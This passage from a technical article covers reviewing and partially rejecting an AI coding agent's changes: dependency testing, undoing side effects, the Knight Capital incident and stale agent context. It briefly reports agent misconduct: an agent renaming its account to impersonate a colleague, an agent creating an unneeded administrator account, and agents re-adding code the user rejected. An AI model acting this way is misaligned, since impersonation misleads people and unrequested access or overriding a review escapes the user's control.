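| Tests written by Code Llama | 79 | 5 of 29 | 0 |
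| Static analysis (Santos de Jesus and colleagues) | 99 | 20 of 33 | 26 |
| Static analysis (as run by Lira and colleagues) | 99 | 15 of 28 | 32 |
| The same with RefFilter | 99 | 14 of 28 | 22 |

The samples overlap, but the studies count different numbers of real cases, so only the last two rows can be compared directly. In a larger set of 1,087 merges, static analysis raised warnings for 425. RefFilter dropped 91 of these, and a manual check confirmed that 68 were refactorings. Most of the mistakes came from treating a change in a variable's type as harmless.

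Generated tests are the easiest of these methods to use for partial acceptance. A tool can generate them from the base and full versions and run them on the accepted one, and the method applies whether a fault comes from added or missing code. The tests would still miss most faults unless they catch a much larger share than they did on merges.

Static analysis is harder to apply here, because the accepted version doesn't contain the rejected lines. A tool could instead analyse the full version, with accepted lines marked as one person's and rejected lines as the other's. In the export example, it might then find that a line in B decides whether C's export handler runs. But A consists only of deletions, which the tool by Santos de Jesus and colleagues ignores.

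Moving the permission checks is close to a refactoring if the reviewer accepts both A and B, since the old handlers remain protected, but accepting A alone changes who can read the reports. A filter based on RefFilter's idea would therefore have to analyze the accepted changes separately from the rejected ones, or it would hide the warning the reviewer needs.

*DeltaImpactFinder* (Dias, Polito and colleagues, 2015) fits partial acceptance more directly. Its prototype lists the links, such as calls between functions, that a change creates in the version where it was written, and compares them with the links it creates in the version that receives it. In the paper's example, a logging library has one function that records a message and another that records a list of messages by calling the first. A programmer adds a filter by replacing the first function. In the receiving version, the second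 function no longer calls the first, so lists of messages bypass the filter. The prototype reports the missing call.

A reviewer would compare the full version, where requests pass through the shared check before reaching C's export handler, with the accepted version, where they reach it directly. A tool could report this difference if it can detect the calls, but web applications often make them indirectly. Dias, Polito and colleagues give no figures for the prototype's accuracy.

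### A three-version check

SAM's second rule has a simple counterpart for partial acceptance, which is to run the same test on the base, full and accepted versions. If the base and full versions agree and the accepted version differs, an accepted change is probably missing something it needs. The agent's complete work preserved the old program's behaviour, so it is unlikely that anyone meant to change it.

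| Base | Full | Accepted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Fail | An accepted change depends on a rejected one |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The reviewer rejected an improvement, or kept part of it without something it needs |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | An improvement works without the rejected changes |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | A rejected change caused the failure |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The accepted changes cause the failure by themselves |

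In the export example, the check could consist of a few requests from an ordinary user who has no permission to read reports:

| Request | Base | Full | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one of the three old reports | Refused | Refused | Report shown |
| Export a report | No such function | Refused | Report exported |

The results for the old reports match the pattern exactly, and the reviewer can see this without reading any code. Nobody has to decide the right answer beforehand either, because sending the same requests to all three versions and comparing the responses is enough. This is useful when a project has few tests.

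Somebody still has to choose the requests, and the rejected changes are a good guide because they show which behaviour may have changed. B concerns permissions, so the obvious test is to send requests from users with different permissions. Goel and colleagues automated a similar step by giving a model the task and the code to be removed, then having it write calls likely to reveal a difference. A reviewer could give a model each rejected change and ask for requests whose answers might depend on it.

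A test can miss a conflict between two changes if its input doesn't make them interact. Barros Filho and Borba (2024) give the example of a shop's billing function in *Using Information Flow to Estimate Interference Between Developers Same Method Contributions*. One programmer adds a 10% discount on items that cost more than 100, and another adds a calculation of the average price. With items at 10, 50 and 300, the second programmer's version gives an average of 120, but the merged version gives 110 because it uses the discounted total. If all three items cost less than 100, both versions give the same average, so a test with only such items would pass on both.

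The check is also weaker for new features. The base version has no export handler, so the reviewer can't use it to confirm that the export should refuse an ordinary user. They learn only that the full and accepted versions differ, which is expected after any rejection that matters. To judge the difference, they have to know what the export should do or compare the export with the old reports.

Sometimes people want the accepted version to behave differently, even when the base and full versions agree. Suppose a program emails confirmations to customers, and an agent removes the old mailing code and adds a new mailing service. The company has decided to stop sending these emails, so the reviewer accepts the removal and rejects the new service. The base and full versions send an email and the accepted version doesn't, as the reviewer intended. Barros Filho and Borba similarly distinguish desired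 from undesired interference when people merge their work. Comparing outputs can't show whether a difference is desired, because that depends on what people wanted.

A response can vary for reasons unrelated to the changes, for example because it contains the current time. Running each request several times on the same version, as SAM does with its tests, helps to identify these cases. An occasional fault may also make results vary, so the reviewer should look at unstable results before discarding them.

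### Finding which rejected change has to return

If a test passes on the full version and fails on the accepted one, at least one rejection is responsible. If there was only one rejection, as in the export example, the reviewer already knows the cause. If there were many, the reviewer could restore the rejected changes one at a time, but this is slow and doesn't always work, because a restored change may need another that is still missing.

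*Delta debugging* searches faster by splitting the changes in half. Zeller developed it in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999) for programs that had stopped working after an update. The method starts from a version that works and a version that fails, and looks for the smallest set of changes between them that causes the failure. For a reviewer, the agent's full version works, the accepted version fails, and the rejections are the changes between them.

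Suppose a reviewer rejects eight units, numbered 1 to 8. Of these, the accepted changes need only unit 8. Each test below includes all the accepted changes and leaves out only the rejected units listed.

| Test | Units left out | Result | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass | Leaving these out together does no harm |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Fail | The cause is among these four |
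| 3 | 5, 6 | Pass | These two are not the cause by themselves |
| 4 | 7, 8 | Fail | The cause is among these two |
| 5 | 7 | Pass | Unit 7 is not the cause by itself |
| 6 | 8 | Fail | Unit 8 has to return |

Finding a single responsible unit among eight takes at most six tests. If the accepted changes had needed unit 1 instead, it would have taken three. Leaving out units 1 to 4, then 1 and 2, then 1 alone would have failed each time, so the search could have skipped the other half at every step. Restoring the units one by one could take eight tests, so delta debugging saves few tests here. With 1,024 rejected hunks, it would take at most 20 tests, while the simpler method could take up to 1,024.

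Test 2 is still needed after test 1 passes, because a failure can require rejections from both halves. In the earlier variant of the export example with two new permission checks, B and G, A exposes the old reports only if the reviewer has rejected both checks. If B and G were in different halves, tests 1 and 2 would both pass. Delta debugging would then search each half separately while leaving out all of the other half. It would find the pair B and G, and restoring either one would prevent the exposure.

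Such combinations take longer to find. In Zeller's examples with eight changes, the search took seven tests when two changes together caused the failure and 14 when all eight did. After restoring what the search has found, the reviewer should run the whole suite again, because another rejection may have caused a separate failure. If the reviewer can't accept a change that has to be restored, they must either drop the code that needs it or have that code rewritten.

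This search assumes that every version can run, but often some can't. For example, leaving out half of the rejected units may remove a function but keep the code that calls it. Zeller therefore allows a third result, *unresolved*, for versions that don't build or can't complete the test. If neither half gives a clear answer, the method divides the units into four groups, then eight, and so on. Leaving out a smaller group produces a version closer to the full one, which is known to run. The method also tries keeping only that group of the rejected units, which produces a version closer to the accepted one.

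Information about the changes can make unresolved results less common. Zeller suggests keeping related changes together, such as those in the same file, and skipping combinations that can't work. If a build fails because a name is missing, the search can add the changes that mention that name and try again.

Zeller tested the method on GDB, a program for finding faults in other programs. An update that changed 178,000 lines had stopped GDB from working properly with DDD, a graphical program that controls it. Zeller divided the update into 8,721 separate changes. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours on a computer of the time, and most of the tests were unresolved. When Zeller grouped the changes by folder, file and shared names, and used the names in build errors, the search took 289 tests and 20 hours.

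Both searches led to the same line, which changed the start of a GDB message from "Arguments to give program" to "Argument list to give program". DDD could no longer parse the message. Because DDD depended on the wording of another program's message, analyzing GDB's code alone would not have revealed the dependency.

Delta debugging doesn't always find the smallest set of changes. If only a few combinations of changes can run and nothing indicates which, the search may miss them. Guaranteeing the smallest set would then require testing every combination, or 256 for eight rejected units. The method also depends on the test, so it can't trace the permission fault in the export example until a test reveals it.

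### Testing many possible selections

Sometimes nobody knows yet which version people will use. For example, an agent might prepare improvements for several teams, each of which will keep different ones. As the number of changes grows, there are soon too many combinations to test them all, but many faults involve only two changes. *Pairwise testing*, which programmers also use for software with many settings, checks for these faults using a small number of versions. For every pair of changes, at least one version contains both, at least one contains neither, and at least one contains each change without the other.

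For the seven changes A to G, six versions are enough:

| Version | Changes included |
|---|---|
| Full | A, B, C, D, E, F, G |
| 1 | A, B, F |
| 2 | A, G |
| 3 | B, C, D |
| 4 | D, E, G |
| 5 | C, E, F |

Take changes A and B. Version 1 contains both, version 2 only A, version 3 only B, and versions 4 and 5 neither. Together with the full version, which the agent has already tested, these five cover all four combinations of every other pair too. The other 122 of the 128 possible versions don't have to be run. The number needed grows slowly with the number of changes. Counting the full version, six are enough for up to ten changes and eight for up to 35, which would cover the typical patch of 21 hunks that Jiang and colleagues found.

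The table also shows what pairwise testing can miss. A exposes the old reports if B and G are both absent, so the fault involves three decisions. The tested versions that contain A are the full version and versions 1 and 2, and each also contains B or G. Even a perfect permissions test would therefore find the old reports private in all six versions, but a team that kept A but neither B nor G would expose them. Twelve well-chosen versions would cover every combination of any three of the seven changes, but could still miss faults that involve four.

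One failure can also hide another. Version 4 contains the export tests, E, without the export handler, C, so those tests fail. If the test run stops there, the team learns nothing about D and G. The list should therefore include only versions that could work given the known dependencies. The version a team chooses may also not be on the list. The reviewer's selection of A, C, D, E and F isn't, so it would still need its own test run.

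Another approach is to test every combination, but only within groups of changes that affect each other. Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *BulkPR-Bench*, a test of how well agents choose which pull requests a project can safely merge. They wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real projects, and some of the pull requests depended on or conflicted with each other. They ran every combination within each group of related pull requests, as well as each project's whole set and some combinations across groups. With two independent groups of ten changes, testing within groups takes about 2,000 versions instead of more than a million.

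The saving depends on knowing which changes are related, and agents are not yet reliable at identifying them. The six models that Xiong and colleagues tested found between 35.2% and 57.7% of the important relations, with more weight given to those whose omission would allow unsafe selections. Some unsafe combinations passed all the tests the agents could see and failed only hidden checks. Only 8 of 324 runs had an agent merge the largest safe selection without also proposing something that had to be rejected. If an agent groups the changes and misses a relation, it puts two dependent changes into different groups, and the tests may never run the combination that breaks them.

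## Undoing what rejection leaves behind

Undoing an edit restores the file's text but leaves the agent's side effects in place, such as the column that D added to the development database. These leftovers can make a broken version pass its tests and can cause trouble long after everyone has forgotten the change that created them.

### What current tools can undo

Before each user prompt, Claude Code saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the code's state that the user can return to later. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints track only the edits that Claude Code makes with its file-editing tools. If it changes a file with a shell command, returning to a checkpoint normally leaves that change in place. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, though, the file does return to its earlier state if an editing tool had also modified it in the main conversation. So when one command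 changes two files, returning to a checkpoint may restore only one of them.

Checkpoints also miss most edits by *subagents* (helper agents that the main agent starts) and normally miss edits that people make outside Claude Code. They skip files that are links to other files, and Claude Code then shows a warning with the number skipped.

Copilot's checkpoints in VS Code have similar limits. They restore the affected files and the conversation, but they don't undo the effects of completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments. For those, Microsoft refers users to Git and to the recovery functions of whichever service the agent changed.

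A broader undo can delete work the user wants to keep. In June 2026, the documentation for Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, described an undo that returned the whole project folder to an earlier state. This reversed the effects of shell commands on the folder's files but also deleted the user's later work. By September, the documentation described a narrower undo that restores only files Copilot changed and skips any that somebody has edited since. A warning on the same page still describes the old behaviour, so it is safer to test the undo on something unimportant first.

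Some tools keep a *shadow repository*, a second Git history that the user doesn't normally see. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project's files there after every action, including shell commands. *OpenDev*, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), has one because its ordinary undo log records only what the agent does with its file tools. For example, the log misses any change `npm install` makes to the file listing the exact versions of a project's packages. A shadow repository records that change, but it contains only files.

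All these functions restore an earlier state, but a reviewer usually wants to remove one change and keep the later ones. If the agent made D before C, restoring the state before D also removes C. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a natural-language command line, would let users undo one operation without undoing those that followed. It would keep the old version of every file an operation modifies until the user gives up the option to undo that operation.

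### A column that exists in only one database

Suppose the reviewer accepts every change in the export example except D, because the reports table already has too many columns. D is a *migration*, a file with instructions for changing a database's structure. The company's release process runs new migrations on the customers' database. The fault then develops as follows:

1. The agent writes D and runs it on the shared development database, which gains the column.
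2. The agent runs the tests in E, which export a report. They pass.
3. The reviewer rejects D. The editor deletes the migration file, but the column stays in the development database.
4. The reviewer runs the tests again on the accepted version. They still pass, because they use the development database.
5. The company releases the accepted version. No migration adds the column to the customers' database, so every export fails.

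Testing a fresh copy of the project's files wouldn't reveal this fault, because those files don't include the database. Comparing the base, full and accepted versions wouldn't reveal it either if all three use the development database.

The remedy is to build and test the accepted version in a clean environment, such as a *container*. A container is an isolated environment that starts from a prepared image of the software it needs. The image must not come from the machine where the agent worked. In the container, the reviewer or an automatic process installs only the packages that the accepted version lists, creates a new database and runs only the accepted migrations. In this case, the first export test would fail because the column is missing.

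Running the accepted migrations on a new, empty database tests whether a new installation works, but existing customers will upgrade a database that already holds data. The company should therefore also run the migrations on a database with the same structure as the customers' and realistic data, because a migration can work on an empty table and fail on one that contains data.

The column in the development database still needs attention after the test. If it requires a value in every row, code that creates reports without setting that value will fail for every programmer who shares the database.

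A leftover change can also reach the production database. Replit, an online service for building applications with an agent, gives each application a development database and a production database, which holds live data. According to Replit, rolling back an application leaves both databases unchanged unless the user chooses to include the development one. The agent can't modify the production database, but when the user publishes the application, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to it. The export would then probably work for customers, but the production database would have the column that the reviewer had rejected. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate procedure for restoring the production database to an earlier time.

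### What an agent believes and what it has changed

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide an agent's state into two parts. Its *epistemic state* is what it has read, concluded and remembered during the task. A program can always return this to an earlier point by deleting the later part of the agent's conversation. The *world state* is everything the agent has changed outside itself, and only some of those changes can be reversed. Zhai and colleagues put actions into four classes:

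| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | It changes nothing in the world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
| Compensable | No exact reversal exists, but another action makes the result acceptable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

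Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting the time limit for requests to 60 seconds is therefore idempotent, even though it changes the system. A reviewer sorting actions should check whether each one changed anything, not whether repeating it is harmless.

An action's class can change over time, so it helps to clean up soon after a rejection. Right after the agent adds the column in D, dropping it restores the database exactly. Once other programmers store values in the column, dropping it destroys their data unless they have a copy.

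People also disagree about which actions are compensable and which are irreversible. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) counts it as not compensable, because the paper requires that a compensation restore the earlier state. A correction is often enough for an email with a wrong date, but not for one that disclosed a customer's private report.

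*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a repository. Instead of looking for Alex, the agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for 81 turns. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept the wrong name.

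In the same study, a language model traced each of 95 failed runs to the origin of its failure. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring only the agent can also do new damage, since an agent that has lost its record of a payment may make it again. The opposite problem arises when the agent continues the task with work the reviewer has rejected still in its memory.

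### Compensating in reverse order

Database programmers faced a similar problem with long tasks. A *transaction* groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Long transactions can severely slow a busy system, and undoing one can require undoing others. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem therefore proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, each with a *compensation*, an action that offsets its effects.

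If steps T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub> and so on have compensations C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and so on, and T<sub>4</sub> fails, the full sequence is T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>, C<sub>3</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>, C<sub>1</sub>. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. If the trip is impossible without a car, the agent has to cancel the hotel and then the flight, or the customer will pay for both.

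The same method applies when a reviewer rejects finished work. Suppose the reviewer rejects the whole export feature (C, D and E), and the agent took five actions outside the diff while building it:

| Agent's action, in order | Compensation | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Added the column to the development database | Drop the column | Fifth |
| Raised the test server's time limit from 30 to 60 seconds | Set it back to 30 | Fourth |
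| Created a folder on a remote storage service | Delete the folder | Third |
| Stored a sample export in the folder | Delete the sample | Second |
| Emailed two colleagues a link to the sample | Tell them that the link will stop working | First |

Undoing actions in reverse order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If the storage service deletes only empty folders, the sample must be deleted before the folder. The colleagues should also get a warning before the link breaks.

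The time limit shows why somebody has to prepare for compensation in advance. After the agent changes it from 30 to 60, the server's settings contain only the new number. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example to explain why a system has to record the old value before an agent acts. The system must also record whether there was an old value, because if the agent introduced the setting, the right compensation is to delete it.

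A saga normally undoes everything, which is more than a partial rejection requires. If the reviewer wants to keep the export but not the remote storage, only the last three actions in the table need compensation. Those compensations still have to run in reverse order, and somebody has to check that the remaining work doesn't use the folder.

Cleanup is harder when others have used what the rejected work left behind. If another agent has started saving its own files in the folder, deleting the folder would destroy work that nobody rejected. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* raises the same difficulty for agents whose actions interleave, since compensating for one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

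### Rollback systems for agents

Programmers know a conventional program's steps in advance and can write a compensation for each, but an agent decides what to do as it goes. SagaLLM, a system Edward Chang and Longling Geng published in 2025, has a language model plan the task beforehand and choose a compensation for every step. Perera and colleagues object that the model can choose wrongly, and that an unexpected failure can send the system into an expensive cycle of replanning.

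In the paper's own system, RAC, ordinary software records every action in a log. If an action fails, RAC tries it again and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs the compensation for each action. It looks for the compensation first in the tool's description, then in the developer's settings, and uses a language model only if neither specifies one. On complex problems from two benchmarks, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery by language model, in both time and the amount of text the models had to process.

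If RAC finds no compensation for an action, it treats the action as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A reviewer should instead assume that the action has side effects, because actions that can't be undone also have no compensation.

Files and remote services also have to return to the same point. Suppose an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If the user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the corrections remain. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both together. To save a restore point, the system pauses the agent's environment, copies the files and running programs, and records the current position in the log of remote actions. To return to that point, it runs a compensating action for each later remote action, in reverse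 order, and then restores the local copy.

For databases, Planarian saves the old contents of rows before the agent changes or deletes them, and records which rows the agent adds. Restoring saved rows doesn't remove a new column such as D's, which needs its own compensation. Planarian refuses any remote request that it can't compensate. In 50 database tasks, saving and restoring both kinds of state added 3% to the total time, so the added time is no longer a strong reason to do without it. But Planarian relies on nobody else changing the part of the remote service that the agent uses, which can't be assumed for a development database that several programmers share.

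A compensation can be wrong even if it was written for that specific action. Sah and colleagues asked a model for 600 changes to an agent's own tools and settings, each with instructions for undoing it. Of the 478 changes that worked as intended, 197 (41%) had undo instructions that failed when the researchers tested them from a range of starting states. Asking the model to try again fixed none of these.

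One reason was that the available undo commands were too limited. They could restore a setting, for example, but not the order of processing steps. A program with access to the correct starting states could write working instructions for only 48 of the 197 changes with these commands, and for 191 with a larger set. Given the larger set, the model itself could undo 142 of the 143 changes that needed it. Of the 48 changes that the original commands could undo, the model undid 38 once it learned exactly which parts of the state it had failed to restore. A compensation therefore needs its own test, which should confirm that the old state has returned, not just that the command ran without an error.

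Another approach is to stop an agent before it does something that nobody can undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a tool of the same name that looks for a way to reverse each action before it runs, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. They tested it with six models on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business, and fell for the two strongest models in both the airline and shop tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so POLAR may have prevented damage that they don't show. But some tasks require an irreversible action, and for those it makes more sense to ask a person first than to block the action.

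How much an agent undoes also matters. When a user changes a request halfway through a task, Zhai and colleagues have the agent find the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. The agent undoes what it can from that action onward, then continues from the point just before it. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent undid everything and started again. The results were about equally good, scoring 3.07 and 3.17 respectively on a scale from 1 to 5.

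The new rule took fewer actions than a full restart, but the models processed slightly more text. The tools were simulated, and each new request contradicted one particular action, which made the conflict easier to isolate than it might be in real work. The rule also undoes more than a reviewer needs, because it reverses everything after the conflict, including unrelated actions.

Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next and found that only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. The share among finished products may be higher, because the survey includes benchmarks and background literature, which wouldn't be expected to have one. For now, a reviewer can't count on the agent's software to clean up after a rejection.

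### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Code can also stay behind when a new version reaches only some of the machines that should run it. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the events were these:

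1. Knight's system for sending orders to the stock markets contained a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code in place. A *flag*, a setting with the value yes or no, still activated it.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it used the same flag.
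4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers. Knight had no rule that a second person should check, and nobody noticed the omission.
5. On 1 August, orders arrived with the flag set to yes. Seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because nothing told it to stop.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

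The flag's new meaning depended on Power Peg being removed from every server. Nobody at Knight had rejected that removal, but the old code stayed on the eighth server as if someone had. A reviewer could create the same combination by accepting an agent's change that reuses an old setting and rejecting the change that deletes the code behind it.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders with the flag kept arriving and now activated Power Peg, the old code, on those servers too. Power Peg had been harmless for years only because no orders carried the flag. Anyone restoring an old version therefore has to check first that everything sending it data is still compatible with it.

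Before the market opened, the leftover code also caused an internal system to send staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. An error message that names something the company no longer uses is a good reason to look for leftover code. Comparing the code on all eight servers would have revealed it before any trading began.

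### Sorting the actions outside the diff

After a partial rejection, the reviewer can deal with side effects in four steps:

1. **List the actions.** The log of commands and tool calls is a better source than the agent's summary. It may be long, since agents run so many shell commands, but the reviewer can cross out those that only read something. Comparing installed packages, database structure and running programs before and after the task can reveal effects that the log doesn't make obvious.
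2. **Match each action to the changes that needed it.** The agent can suggest the matches, and the reviewer should check them. One action may serve several changes.
3. **Keep, compensate or record.** If an accepted change needs the result of an action, keep it and make sure that the accepted files can reproduce it elsewhere. If only rejected changes needed it, compensate it, starting with the latest action. If nobody can undo it, or if other people now rely on it, record what happened and tell whoever it affects.
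4. **Check the result.** Confirm that each compensation restored the earlier state, and test the accepted version in a clean environment.

Suppose again that the reviewer rejects the export feature and keeps the new permission check and the tidier logging. Some of the decisions might be:

| Action | Needed by | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Added the column to the development database | C and D, both rejected | Drop the column, after checking that nobody has stored data in it |
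| Installed a package for checking permissions | B, accepted | Keep it, and confirm that the accepted files list the package |
| Emailed a link to the sample export | C, rejected | Send a correction and record who received the link |
| Created a new administrator account | No change | Find out why the agent created it and whether anyone has used it, then remove it |

An action that matches no change deserves the most attention. The agent may have needed the administrator account only to run its tests, but the account gives access to every report, and accepting or rejecting the six changes would not remove the account.

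## Continuing with the agent after a partial rejection

Rejecting a change returns the file to its earlier state but usually leaves the agent's record of the session as it was. This record is the conversation that the language model receives at every step, including the user's requests, the files the agent has read, its edits and the results of its commands. After a rejection, the record still includes the rejected code, and often nothing marks that code as gone. If the user then asks for more work, the agent may build on a version of the project that no longer exists.

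### How rejected work comes back

Suppose the reviewer in the export example has rejected B, the shared permission check, and now asks the agent for a second export format. Going by its record, the agent still expects the shared check to run before every handler. It can go wrong in three ways:

- It calls a function that B defined. The program fails with an error, so somebody will probably notice.
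- It adds B again, because it takes the missing code for a mistake. The reviewer has to spot B among the new changes and reject it a second time.
- It writes another export handler without a permission check. Nothing fails, and any user can now export reports in two formats.

Users have reported the first two. In *Working with large AI diffs*, a user of the Cursor editor complains that after they accept only some changes, the AI "assumes it was all accepted", then relies on code that isn't in the file or adds it back. In another Cursor report, *Agent keeps applying removed code*, code that a user deleted during review came back with the agent's next changes. These reports show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

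Rejected work may remain in the agent's conversation, depending on how the user removes it. According to Microsoft, Undo in VS Code reverts an edit "without rewinding the agent conversation". Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI let users restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code leaves the conversation out of date, and Gemini CLI's *Rewind* warns users that they may have to tell the model about the changed files. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent's edits in the files but removes the agent's record of making them. Restoring both keeps the files and conversation consistent, but it suits a partial rejection only if the rejected work came last.

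### Telling the agent what has changed

According to a support reply in *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*, Cursor automatically sends the agent a diff of the user's manual edits between requests, along with an instruction to leave reverted code alone. The reply calls this instruction "a guideline, not a hard rule", and agents still overwrite some edits. The reply advises users to start their next request by naming the edit and asking the agent to keep it.

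Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, compared several ways of telling an agent that a file has changed. They falsified some facts in a folder of documents and gave agents 40 questions about it. As soon as an agent had read a false passage, they restored the original text, so the agent's record contained something that was no longer in the file, as it does after a rejection. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

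| What happened after the text changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got no notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| It got a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| It had to look at a diff of the change | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| A tool corrected or removed the old text in the record | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The short notice helped mainly when the agent reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs in which it did so, but in only six of the other 22. The diff worked better, but the models had to process 60% to 83% more text than with no notice. When the record was corrected, they processed slightly less text than with no notice.

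Concord, the tool that corrects the record, links each passage the agent has read to the file it came from. If the file changes slightly, Concord updates the passage. If the file changes a lot, Concord hides the passage and instructs the agent to reread the file. But it doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent based on the old text. In the export example, it could remove B's code from the record but leave the agent's conclusion that handlers need no check of their own, which is more dangerous than the code. Another limitation is that the tests used questions about documents, where one wrong fact leads to one wrong answer, while in code a wrong fact rarely causes just one error.

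### Outdated search indexes

Some agents look up code in an index, a prepared list of a project's functions and the calls between them. When a reviewer rejects a change, the file is updated immediately, but the index may be updated later. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) shows that a single answer from the index can then combine information from two versions of the project.

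In Shi's example, a programmer renames a function and updates the code that calls it. The tool reads the calling code directly from the file, which has the new name, but takes the list of calls from the index, which still has the old one. An agent that receives both may conclude that a call is broken and try to repair it. An answer taken entirely from the old version would be out of date but consistent, and a tool could label it as old.

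Two of the three tools that Shi tested with this renaming gave a mixed answer in all 30 trials. The third, Shi's own Codetrip, never did, because it waits or reports that it has no answer until every part of the index matches the same version. In an earlier comparison, Shi let Codetrip combine new files with an old index, and only two of 150 trials went wrong. One of these was a mixed answer less than a millisecond after the edit, and the correct answer was available within a second. However, one of the other tools stayed out of date until somebody told it to rebuild its index. Rebuilding the index or having the agent read the files directly is therefore safer after a rejection.

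### What agents do when a user changes the code

Users often edit a project while an agent is working on it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions. To see how agents cope, they built SWE-Touch, a test in which somebody changes the code during the task and gets it wrong. It works as follows:

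1. Three models attempt each task, which shows where in the project the important code is.
2. A separate agent writes a small edit to that code. The edit looks plausible but conflicts with the task. On average, it changes seven lines.
3. When the model under test reaches the same code, the system applies the edit and sends a message in the user's name. It can do this up to three times.
4. The message claims that the edit is correct. Later messages insist that the model stop reverting it.
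5. The task's tests determine whether the model has succeeded.

In one task, Django, a web framework, saved a renamed item to the wrong database when a program used several. The inserted edit skipped the renaming for every database except the default one. GLM 5.1 found and corrected the faulty line but left the inserted lines in place, and its solution failed the tests.

Tan and colleagues ran nine models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three times with the edits and three times without. The table lists the models from smallest to largest loss.

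| Model | Tasks solved without edits | Tasks solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The average loss was 7.7 percentage points, ranging from 1.3 for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B, the weakest model. How well a model worked alone didn't reliably predict its loss. For example, MiniMax M2.7 ranked third without edits and second-worst with them.

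The interruption itself doesn't seem to cause the lower scores. Seven of the models also received edits that were a correct step towards the solution, and their average score fell by only 0.1 points. With the conflicting edits, it fell by 7.2 points. The comparison is slightly unequal because the helpful edits came only once per task, but a single conflicting edit with its message was enough to lower MiniMax M2.7's score by 12 points.

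For four models, Tan and colleagues also separated the edit from the message. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Message only | Edit without a message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |

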